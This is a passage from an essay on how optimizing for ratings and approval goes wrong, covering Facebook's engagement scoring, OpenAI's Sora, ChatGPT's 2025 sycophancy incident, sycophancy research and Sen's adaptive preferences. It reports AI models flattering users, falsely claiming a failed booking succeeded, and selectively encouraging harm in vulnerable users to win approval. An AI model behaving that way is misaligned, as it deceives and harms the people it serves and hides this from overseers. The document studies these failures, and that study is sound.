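To measure meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments to see how extra likes and comments affected how much people posted. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) gives the resulting scale, in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment needed roughly five different words to be significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were,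 such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose the cellist posts a rehearsal photo and gets 60 likes from friends. If friends count in full, the photo earns 60 points. A stranger then posts that amateur quartets are a waste of time, and ten other strangers each reply with a one-sentence insult. His post earns 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points. The discount for strangers cuts each insult from 30 points to 9, which still equals nine likes from friends. The scale scores insults and kind words the same way. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

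Facebook's researchers soon saw the effects, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative. Political parties also responded to the new algorithm, which is an example of adversarial Goodhart. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

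Much of this evidence comes from publishers who had lost traffic and from parties with a motive to blame Facebook for their own negativity. The results of controlled tests are milder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook test in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. In another, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. This is probably the most important result, because Facebook had publicly justified the change as a way to improve wellbeing. Facebook was able to raise its new measure, but doing so didn't noticeably improve the wellbeing it was meant to serve.

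The angry emoji has attracted more attention than it deserves. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that, starting in 2017, Facebook counted emoji reactions five times as much as likes. But Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all the new reactions had this weight, and people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", according to the Cato Institute. A five-word angry comment could also earn six times as many points as an angry emoji. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 and then, in autumn 2020, to zero, but angry comments could still earn points.

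Staff also proposed larger fixes, including an end to boosting posts that the algorithm expected to spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, this reduced false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She recorded that he was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI for its users' sake, but Zuckerberg was now willing to reject a change that might have helped them in order to protect it.

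Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president responsible for ranking, replied that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that the company had a team to find and limit such abuse. In a memo titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook told its staff that research on wellbeing had heavily influenced the change. It added that people who see more posts from friends and family will also see more from a "rogue uncle", and that American polarization began decades before social media. The last point is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of the country's divisions, but the algorithm could still have rewarded angry posts.

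### Does a better measure keep people coming back?

Facebook's dilemma would disappear if measures that suited users better also suited the company. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this. Their participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a platform than a chronological feed does, but most also thought that adding quality measures often keeps more people coming back in the long term.

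The benefit of favoring quality can take months or years to appear. Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Companies typically test new features for only a week or two, so they could easily get decisions like these wrong. The town's designer would be even more likely to get them wrong, because it keeps or undoes each change after a single night of ratings.

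The evidence on surveys was thinner in 2024. Five of the seven platforms already used survey predictions. Several said that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but others didn't, and the result depended on the wording of the question. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

Meta has since published results from a test on more than 10 million people, in which its survey-trained model increased high ratings by 5.4 percent and engagement by 5.2 percent, and reduced low ratings by 6.84 percent. These are the company's own figures. The ratings are also weak evidence of improvement if they come from the same question whose answers the model was trained to predict, because optimizing for a measure should raise scores on it.

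In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also looked for the best question to ask viewers. They collected almost 200,000 answers in 18 countries to three questions about recommended videos: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. The question about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day. When they added predicted answers to the ranking, engagement, retention and content quality all improved over 14 days.

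Asking people whether they will return unsurprisingly predicts whether they do. More worryingly, the company judges a survey question by how well it predicts behaviour, even though it turned to surveys because behaviour was an unreliable guide to what people want. For example, a student who would pay to have TikTok removed from her university could honestly answer that she is very likely to open it tomorrow.

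Platforms could instead ask people how their lives are going, but changes to a feed usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual significance level, and about 157,000 in each for an effect of 0.01. Companies test many small changes, so they rely on narrow questions about single videos, whose answers shift more easily.

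A world designer controls much more of people's lives and could have much larger effects. But if it divided the town's four thousand residents into two groups, it could reliably detect only effects above about 0.09 standard deviations. It could make hundreds of changes that each did harm just below that threshold. In a personal universe, Ines is the only real resident, so the designer has nobody to compare her with.

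### Sora's two promises

OpenAI chose to judge Sora by a question about people's whole lives. Sora, released on 30 September 2025, is an iPhone app for making short AI-generated videos, including ones of oneself and one's friends, and for scrolling through other people's. In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that he knew how addictive such a service could become and could imagine it ending with everyone "sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it.

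He therefore promised to optimize for long-term satisfaction. His test was that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service. Few companies say in advance what result would make them withdraw a product. OpenAI also said it would "periodically poll users on their wellbeing", according to *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (O'Brien, 2025).

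Altman also promised to understand users' "true goals" and help achieve them. Someone who wanted to get fit would see motivating fitness videos, and someone who wanted to start a business would learn the skills. But if users "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help with that too, because OpenAI didn't want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

These promises conflict when people want something now that they will later regret. Suppose Ines asks Sora for three hours of videos about feuding neighbours every evening. If Sora provides them, she may say after six months that they made her life worse. Refusing her request because Sora predicts this would be paternalistic. "Truly" could be read to exclude wishes she will regret, but then the company would have to decide which of her wishes are true goals, which is the judgement Altman said he didn't want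 to make.

User controls can partly solve this problem. Altman wanted people to be able to tell Sora what kind of videos they would like and for how long. If Ines set a half-hour limit when she was thinking clearly on Sunday morning and the app enforced it on Monday night, it would be following her considered decision. This works only if she foresees the problem and can't cancel the limit the moment it annoys her. She might also endorse an evening of angry videos after careful thought, in which case the two promises wouldn't conflict.

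### Looking back over six months

The test has weaknesses even if everyone answers honestly. Ines has to guess how her life would have gone without Sora. If she spent the winter on it and was miserable, she can't tell whether she would have been happier without it or just as miserable with a different app. The effects may also be too small to notice. The average gain from six weeks off Facebook was too slight for anyone to detect in their own life from memory.

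OpenAI could have supplied the missing comparison by making a random group wait six months for access and then asking both groups the same questions. This would have measured the average effect, but not the proportion of people who were better off, which Altman's test depends on. His test also ignores how much each person gains or loses, so Sora would pass even if 60 percent of users were slightly better off and 40 percent were much worse off.

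Surveying only the people who stay would also skew the result. Suppose 1,000 people join and 600 leave within six months. Of the 400 who stay, 300 say that Sora improved their lives, so it passes with 75 percent. If only 180 of those who left agree, the figure for everyone who joined is 48 percent, and Sora fails. To measure this, the company would have to find the people who left and persuade them to answer. This might have mattered in practice, since Sora's users reportedly fell from a million to fewer than 500,000. Those who stay may also judge the app differently after six months because it has changed what they want, and a better sample can't fix that.

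The test is also too slow to run a feed, because an algorithm has to choose the next video now and the result for the last one takes six months. The algorithm needs a faster signal that predicts that result, which brings back all the problems with clicks, stars and comments.

### What Sora ranked by, and why it closed

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026) sets out four principles: optimize for creativity, put users in control, prioritize connection, and balance safety with freedom. The ranking favoured active participation over passive scrolling, and posts from people the user was connected with over posts from strangers. Facebook had given similar reasons for its 2018 change.

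The signals it lists include views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's followers and the user's ChatGPT history. Most record behaviour, and none is a survey answer or a measure of wellbeing. The list only gives examples, so OpenAI could have used such measures without mentioning them. But long-term satisfaction, the first principle at launch, is not among the four.

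On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app stopped working on 26 April. The first public users could have reached six months of use six days after the announcement, which left OpenAI almost four weeks to ask them about it before the app closed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from either the six-month test or the wellbeing polls.

OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Sora used a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it, and OpenAI was giving priority to business products. Axios also cites a report that downloads had fallen by 45 percent by January. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, puts Sora's cost at about $1 million a day.

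Çelebi also reports that Altman gave a different explanation in a podcast interview after the announcement. He said Sora would have needed addictive features to succeed commercially, and that he closed it rather than add them. If this second-hand account is right, the decision is to his credit, and it suggests that a feed without such features struggles to cover its costs. But the explanation also flatters him, and high costs and falling use would have been reason enough to close Sora. None of these accounts mentions users saying that Sora had made their lives worse, which was Altman's stated condition for closing it.

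Closing a designed world that failed such a test would be much harder than closing Sora, whose users lost an app. If the town closed, all its residents would lose, at once, everything that people lose by leaving. Ines might believe that she would have been happier if she had never moved there and still vote to keep it open.

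## ChatGPT trained on thumbs-up: approval as the target

Chatbot companies can get feedback much faster than Sora's six-month test allows. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI can learn within seconds whether that user approved of an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on these clicks, along with several other changes, and ChatGPT began to flatter people and encourage their worst impulses.

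### How approval becomes a training target

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using an enormous collection of writing. They then train it to imitate good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Because people can't rate every answer, one of these signals usually comes from a reward model trained on their past ratings.

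Suppose Ines asks a chatbot whether her quartet is ready to perform in public. The chatbot could tell her frankly that the slow movement needs another month, or flatter her by saying that audiences will love it. If people who ask such questions usually prefer flattering answers, the reward model will score those answers higher, and training will produce more of them. A chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests is called sycophancy.

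Developers usually combine approval with other signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for the model, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

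| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The ranking flips when thumbs ratings make up about 43 percent of the total. A developer could raise the weight of these ratings from 20 to 40 percent, see the same answer rank first, and conclude that a little more would be safe.

### The update of April 2025

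OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

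By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two reports on the incident, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, with generally good results. Its safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the chatbot. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well on such a test because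 of that flaw.

None of the automated tests tracked sycophancy, though some measured things other than approval. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but couldn't support this with a number. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

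OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the dates. The company called it an early assessment, and because several changes arrived together, the incident alone can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure didn't come from overlooking the problem.

People liked the new version in a test, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of its release. In its first report, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Ines might enjoy hearing that her question is brilliant and click thumbs-up, but grow suspicious when ChatGPT says the same about her next twenty questions.

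OpenAI therefore promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, as Altman would promise for Sora five months later. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. These checks are more useful for detecting sycophancy, since a model whose flattery users never notice could score well on long-term satisfaction too.

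### Learning whom to manipulate

The 2025 update flattered so many people that the company noticed. Training on approval can also produce a chatbot that manipulates a few users and behaves well with nearly everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this the year before the update, using simulated users and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

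The model held conversations, received the equivalent of thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and went through several rounds of training on the results. In one setting, it had to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model gave mostly sensible advice at first, but after a few rounds it encouraged them.

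In the therapy-like setting, the researchers then had vulnerable users reward harmful encouragement and the others reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved properly with everyone else.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users give a thumbs-up to good advice and 20 percent give one to harmful encouragement. Among vulnerable users, suppose the figures are 30 percent for good advice and 90 percent for harmful encouragement.

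| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Training for the highest average leads to the result in the last row. A company watching this average would see what looks like a modest improvement of 1.2 points in approval. Standard tests could miss the problem too. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety data or filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in others it did little or led to subtler manipulation.

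The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the result suggests that an AI that designs worlds could give reasons that sound caring even when approval had shaped its behaviour.

The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people, because language models played the users and the researchers instructed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. Real people may show their vulnerability less clearly, or may later give the advice a thumbs-down. The researchers call one of their settings unrealistic, but they argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback, and that testing it on real people would raise ethical problems. Their defence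 is fair, but the experiment shows only what training can do if such users exist and the model can identify them.

Some real users seek out affirmation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments on them. Many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, but people who were isolated, traumatized or struggling with their mental health often wanted it. Some posters described dependence, and one with health anxiety complained that the chatbot supplied illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. Others felt that the affirmation helped them, so the researchers advise against removing it entirely. Reddit posts can't show how common each experience is, but they suggest that the same warm answer could comfort one lonely person and harm another.

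### What flattery does to people's judgement

A preference for flattering answers can do more harm if those answers change how people behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they change how people handle conflicts. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49 percent more often than people, on average. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

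The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

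| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. They trusted the supposed human more, but the label did not significantly change how much affirmation swayed their judgement. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

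The comparison exaggerates what an ordinary chatbot does. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiments therefore compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and don't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. When participants discussed their own conflicts, some may have been in the right, so feeling more certain of it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

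Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

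The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and on problems with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12. The more sycophantic version pulled people back towards their leanings, but didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to increase the gap.

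Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Someone who wants to keep all her money may hear three arguments for doing so and one against, and the one against may be new to her. This doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, since the more sycophantic version did push people in the expected direction. The topic also matters because few people's self-respect depends on an investment puzzle. Ines has a lot to lose by admitting she treated the cellist badly, and the cellist isn't there to give his side.

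### Do people want to be flattered?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred affirmation to criticism, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy finished with the right answer on 82 percent of questions, the version with no special instructions on 60 percent, and the most sycophantic version on 9 percent.

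In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version of the chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots to improve emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

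The instructions affected tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its honesty. The researchers measured accuracy in separate tests, so people weren't choosing false answers over true ones. Even so, a company that trained on these ratings would have no reason to make its chatbot more accurate, and some reason not to. If approval peaks at moderate flattery, optimizing for it should produce a moderately flattering chatbot rather than ever more absurd praise, whether or not that serves users well.

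People can also prefer less helpful answers when no flattery is involved. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight rhetorical styles. A style that explained the evidence step by step raised the share of correct judgements by about 22 percentage points. Participants said it made them think more, but they ranked it third. Their favourite style mixed the evidence with distracting context. Many found it quick and easy, though it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

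The ranking is weak evidence, because participants saw each style with only five claims and third place was statistically indistinguishable from the next few. Sabouri and colleagues also call the step-by-step style the most accurate in one passage and a plain statement of the evidence the most accurate in another. A stronger finding is that people became more confident after advice in every style, including those that didn't make them more accurate, so a designer that judged styles by how sure people felt would rate them all well.

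People who need correction may be especially poor judges of whether they got it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant misunderstood the problem, ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's direct correction, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. Training the chatbot on that rating would have taught it to stop correcting people.

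### Sycophancy in current models

Independent tests in 2026 still find a good deal of sycophancy. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions on 72 to 80 percent of questions in three sets. A model that ignored those opinions would be expected to agree about half the time. Naveed and Fain also gave it 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side. In about a quarter of them, it told both people they were not in the wrong.

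Sycophancy doesn't seem to be getting steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend. The chatbot in their main experiment was about as sycophantic as the average. Their comparison covers only first replies, and GPT-5.4-mini is one small model, so neither result shows how the most capable systems behave in long conversations. Simple instructions can reduce sycophancy. In one of the three sets of questions, the accurate version agreed with users on 55 percent of questions, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary version. However, people found the accurate version less satisfying.

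### What an average hides in the town

Suppose the designer finds that 80 lonely residents, 2 percent of the town, rate their days 9 instead of 6 when it surrounds them with simulated admirers and encourages them to drop their remaining friends. The town's average rises by 0.06, so the designer keeps the change, as it would keep any other change that raised the average.

The town's builders might try to prevent this by watching the lowest ratings as well as the average. That would help if the victims knew they were suffering, because they would give low ratings. The lonely residents are harder to protect because their ratings are high, and those harmed most might rank near the top.

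Asking the same question again wouldn't expose the problem either. The builders could hold back a thousand nights of ratings from the designer and find that it predicted them very accurately, but this wouldn't show that people who gave high ratings were living well. They would need evidence of a kind the designer hadn't learned to improve, such as the observations of a visiting old friend or a doctor who knew the resident before.

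Such evidence is often vague. A friend might only say that Ines seems different, just as OpenAI's testers could only say that the model felt slightly off. The builders would have to give that remark more weight than a year of rising scores. They would also have to keep the friend's opinion out of the designer's training, or the designer would learn to satisfy the friend as well.

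## Contented deprivation: when people adapt to having less

The 80 lonely residents rate their days highly even though the designer has encouraged them to drop their friends. Economists and philosophers studied a similar problem among the poor long before anyone proposed designed worlds. People who have long had very little sometimes say they are content, and it is hard to know how much weight to give their answer.

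The best-known example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). The economist Amartya Sen later pointed out that widows had reported far less illness than widowers, although the widows lived in worse conditions. *Marital status, widowhood duration, gender and health outcomes* describes some of the traditional restrictions on Indian widows, who might shave their heads, wear only plain or white clothes, eat no more than two meals a day, and be forbidden to remarry or attend social gatherings.

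This alone doesn't show that the widows felt well. Some may have felt ill and thought it improper to say so, and others may have understood the question differently. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) reports an observation that a typical rural woman in India, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Whatever the explanation, an official who sent doctors wherever people reported the most illness would have sent them to the widowers.

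### Sen's argument

Sen's argument against relying on contentment has four steps:

1. People in lasting deprivation adjust their desires to what seems possible, because wanting more brings disappointment.
2. Their satisfaction then rises without any improvement in their food, health or freedom.
3. A person can therefore be satisfied and still live badly.
4. So satisfaction cannot be the only measure of how well people live.

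Most of the dispute is about the third step. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with their lot. He thinks we can't believe that this person is doing well. He accepts that happiness is valuable, but holds that other things are valuable too. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this kind of adaptation as a commonly given reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

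A hedonist can resist the third step by insisting that a person who really feels good all day is doing well. But few people in Sen's example would, because illness and overwork hurt even after people stop complaining about them. A hedonist can therefore accept the fourth step if "satisfaction" means what people report. The argument is stronger against a designer that collects nightly ratings than against one that could measure pleasure directly.

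Sen proposes looking instead at what people can do or be, which he calls their capabilities. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in community life and appearing in public without shame. Some of these can be assessed with evidence that doesn't depend on people's expectations and that a survey of contentment couldn't reveal. For example, in the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. Sen calculated that with Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

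### A higher rating for a worse town

Lower expectations can raise a person's ratings without changing what she would choose. Suppose Ines has lived in two towns, one with a concert hall and one without, and could have high or low expectations of either.

| Ines's rating | Town with a concert hall | Town without one |
|---|---|---|
| High expectations | 7 | 4 |
| Low expectations | 10 | 8 |

The resident prefers the town with the hall whatever she expects. But an ambitious resident in that town gives a rating of 7, while a resigned one in the town without the hall gives an 8, so a designer that compares ratings will conclude that it should close the hall. Sen describes the general pattern, in which someone whose preferences stay the same may get more satisfaction from a worse bundle of goods in one period than from a better one in another.

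The designer could avoid this mistake by asking Ines to choose between the towns rather than rate the one she is in. As Sen observes, people can still value something they have learned to be happy without. But asking her to choose doesn't help if she has stopped wanting the hall. In that case she has an adaptive preference, one that a person has formed or lowered in response to restricted options.

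People who learn to want less can also end up with less. Sen uses John Nash's bargaining model, in which two people agree on the division that maximizes the product of their gains from cooperating. Suppose a couple have 10 units of food to divide, and neither eats if they fail to agree. If each cares only about their own food, they get 5 units each. Now suppose the wife has learned to value each unit her husband eats a third as much as one she eats herself, while he still cares only about his own food. The product is then highest when he gets 7.5 units and she gets 2.5.

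By her own reckoning, she is as well off as if she had cared only for herself and taken half, since 2.5 + 7.5 ÷ 3 = 5. She has half the food she would have had in that case, but her answers to a questionnaire wouldn't show it. Sen doesn't calculate a particular division, but he predicts that people who attach less value to their own wellbeing will get a worse deal. He also thinks the effect reinforces itself, because whoever does better now tends to get the education and paid work that strengthen their position later. He writes that severe inequalities often last "by making allies out of the deprived".

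### Three accounts of adaptive preferences

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes two lines of criticism. The political theorist Jon Elster objected that the preferences are not autonomous. The other line comes from Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach.

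Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that wanting something one can't have is frustrating, and that an unconscious causal process relieves the frustration by turning people against what they wanted. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Someone who does this may end up with the same desires as the fox, but by choice.

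Nussbaum starts from what people need rather than how their desires arose. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily health, imagination and thought, the company of others, play, and control over one's political and material environment. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that any defence of universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more central than others, and that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She wants governments to secure the opportunities on her list even for people who don't ask for them. People may still choose not to use these opportunities, as when someone with plenty of food fasts.

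The philosopher Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if conditions improved and the person thought it over. In *Adaptive preferences*, she argues against defining such preferences as a lack of autonomy, because that makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She thinks a definition based on wellbeing can allow for differences between cultures.

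Suppose Kamala, a widow in Singur, no longer wants to go to the weddings and festivals that make up most of the village's social life. Whether this is contented deprivation depends on why she stopped wanting to go and on what happens next.

| Kamala's history | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying away hurt, and she gradually came to find weddings vulgar without noticing the change | Sour grapes | She should be able to go, whatever she says now | Adaptive, if she would probably want to go once custom allowed it |
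| She decided to stop minding and practised until she succeeded | Character planning, so no fault | She should be able to go | Adaptive, on the same condition |
| The custom has ended. She has been to several weddings and still prefers to stay at home | No reason to suspect sour grapes | No objection, because she can go | Not adaptive |

Elster differs from the other two about the second row, where Kamala chose her resignation but is just as isolated. He also differs from them in trivial cases. Suppose she once longed for a gold necklace, couldn't afford it, and came to find gold tasteless without noticing the change. Elster would count that as sour grapes too, but Nussbaum and Khader would have no complaint, since she can live well without one.

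While the custom is still in force, Nussbaum can object to it without knowing what Kamala would do if it ended. Khader has to predict what Kamala would do to be sure that her preference is adaptive, though Khader can criticize the custom on other grounds.

Two studies that Sen describes give such predictions some support. Zarina Bhatty interviewed women who made cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and many thought women should have a recognized economic role. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur who produced for the world market but worked at home, where lace making was seen as a spare-time activity. They accepted the view that it wasn't real work. The contrast fits the idea that women think differently about their own claims when they earn an income that others recognize. But the two groups were different women in different trades,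 so the studies don't show that any lace maker would change her mind if she took a job outside her home.

### Why adapting is not a fault in itself

Ines took up the viola because her school had run out of violins, and forty years later she would not swap. If adapting to limited options made a preference defective, her love of the viola would be suspect. So would most people's attachment to their home town, their friends and the music they grew up with, because nobody chooses from every possibility.

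Staying bitter would not have helped Kamala either. She would be just as isolated, and resentful too. Her problem is that she is cut off from other people, and her adaptation matters mainly because it hides this from anyone who relies on her answers.

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. An injured footballer who takes up chess because she can no longer run may be making good use of the life she has. Bruckner separates worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal of them, a test close to reflective endorsement.

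This test works well for Ines, who can compare the viola with other instruments and explain what she likes about it. It is less reliable for Kamala, because her standards may have adapted along with her desires. Sen notes that deprived people may not realize that society could change and may accept the established order as legitimate. If Kamala believes widows bring bad luck to weddings, thinking longer could strengthen her wish to stay away. She also needs new information and people she can safely disagree with.

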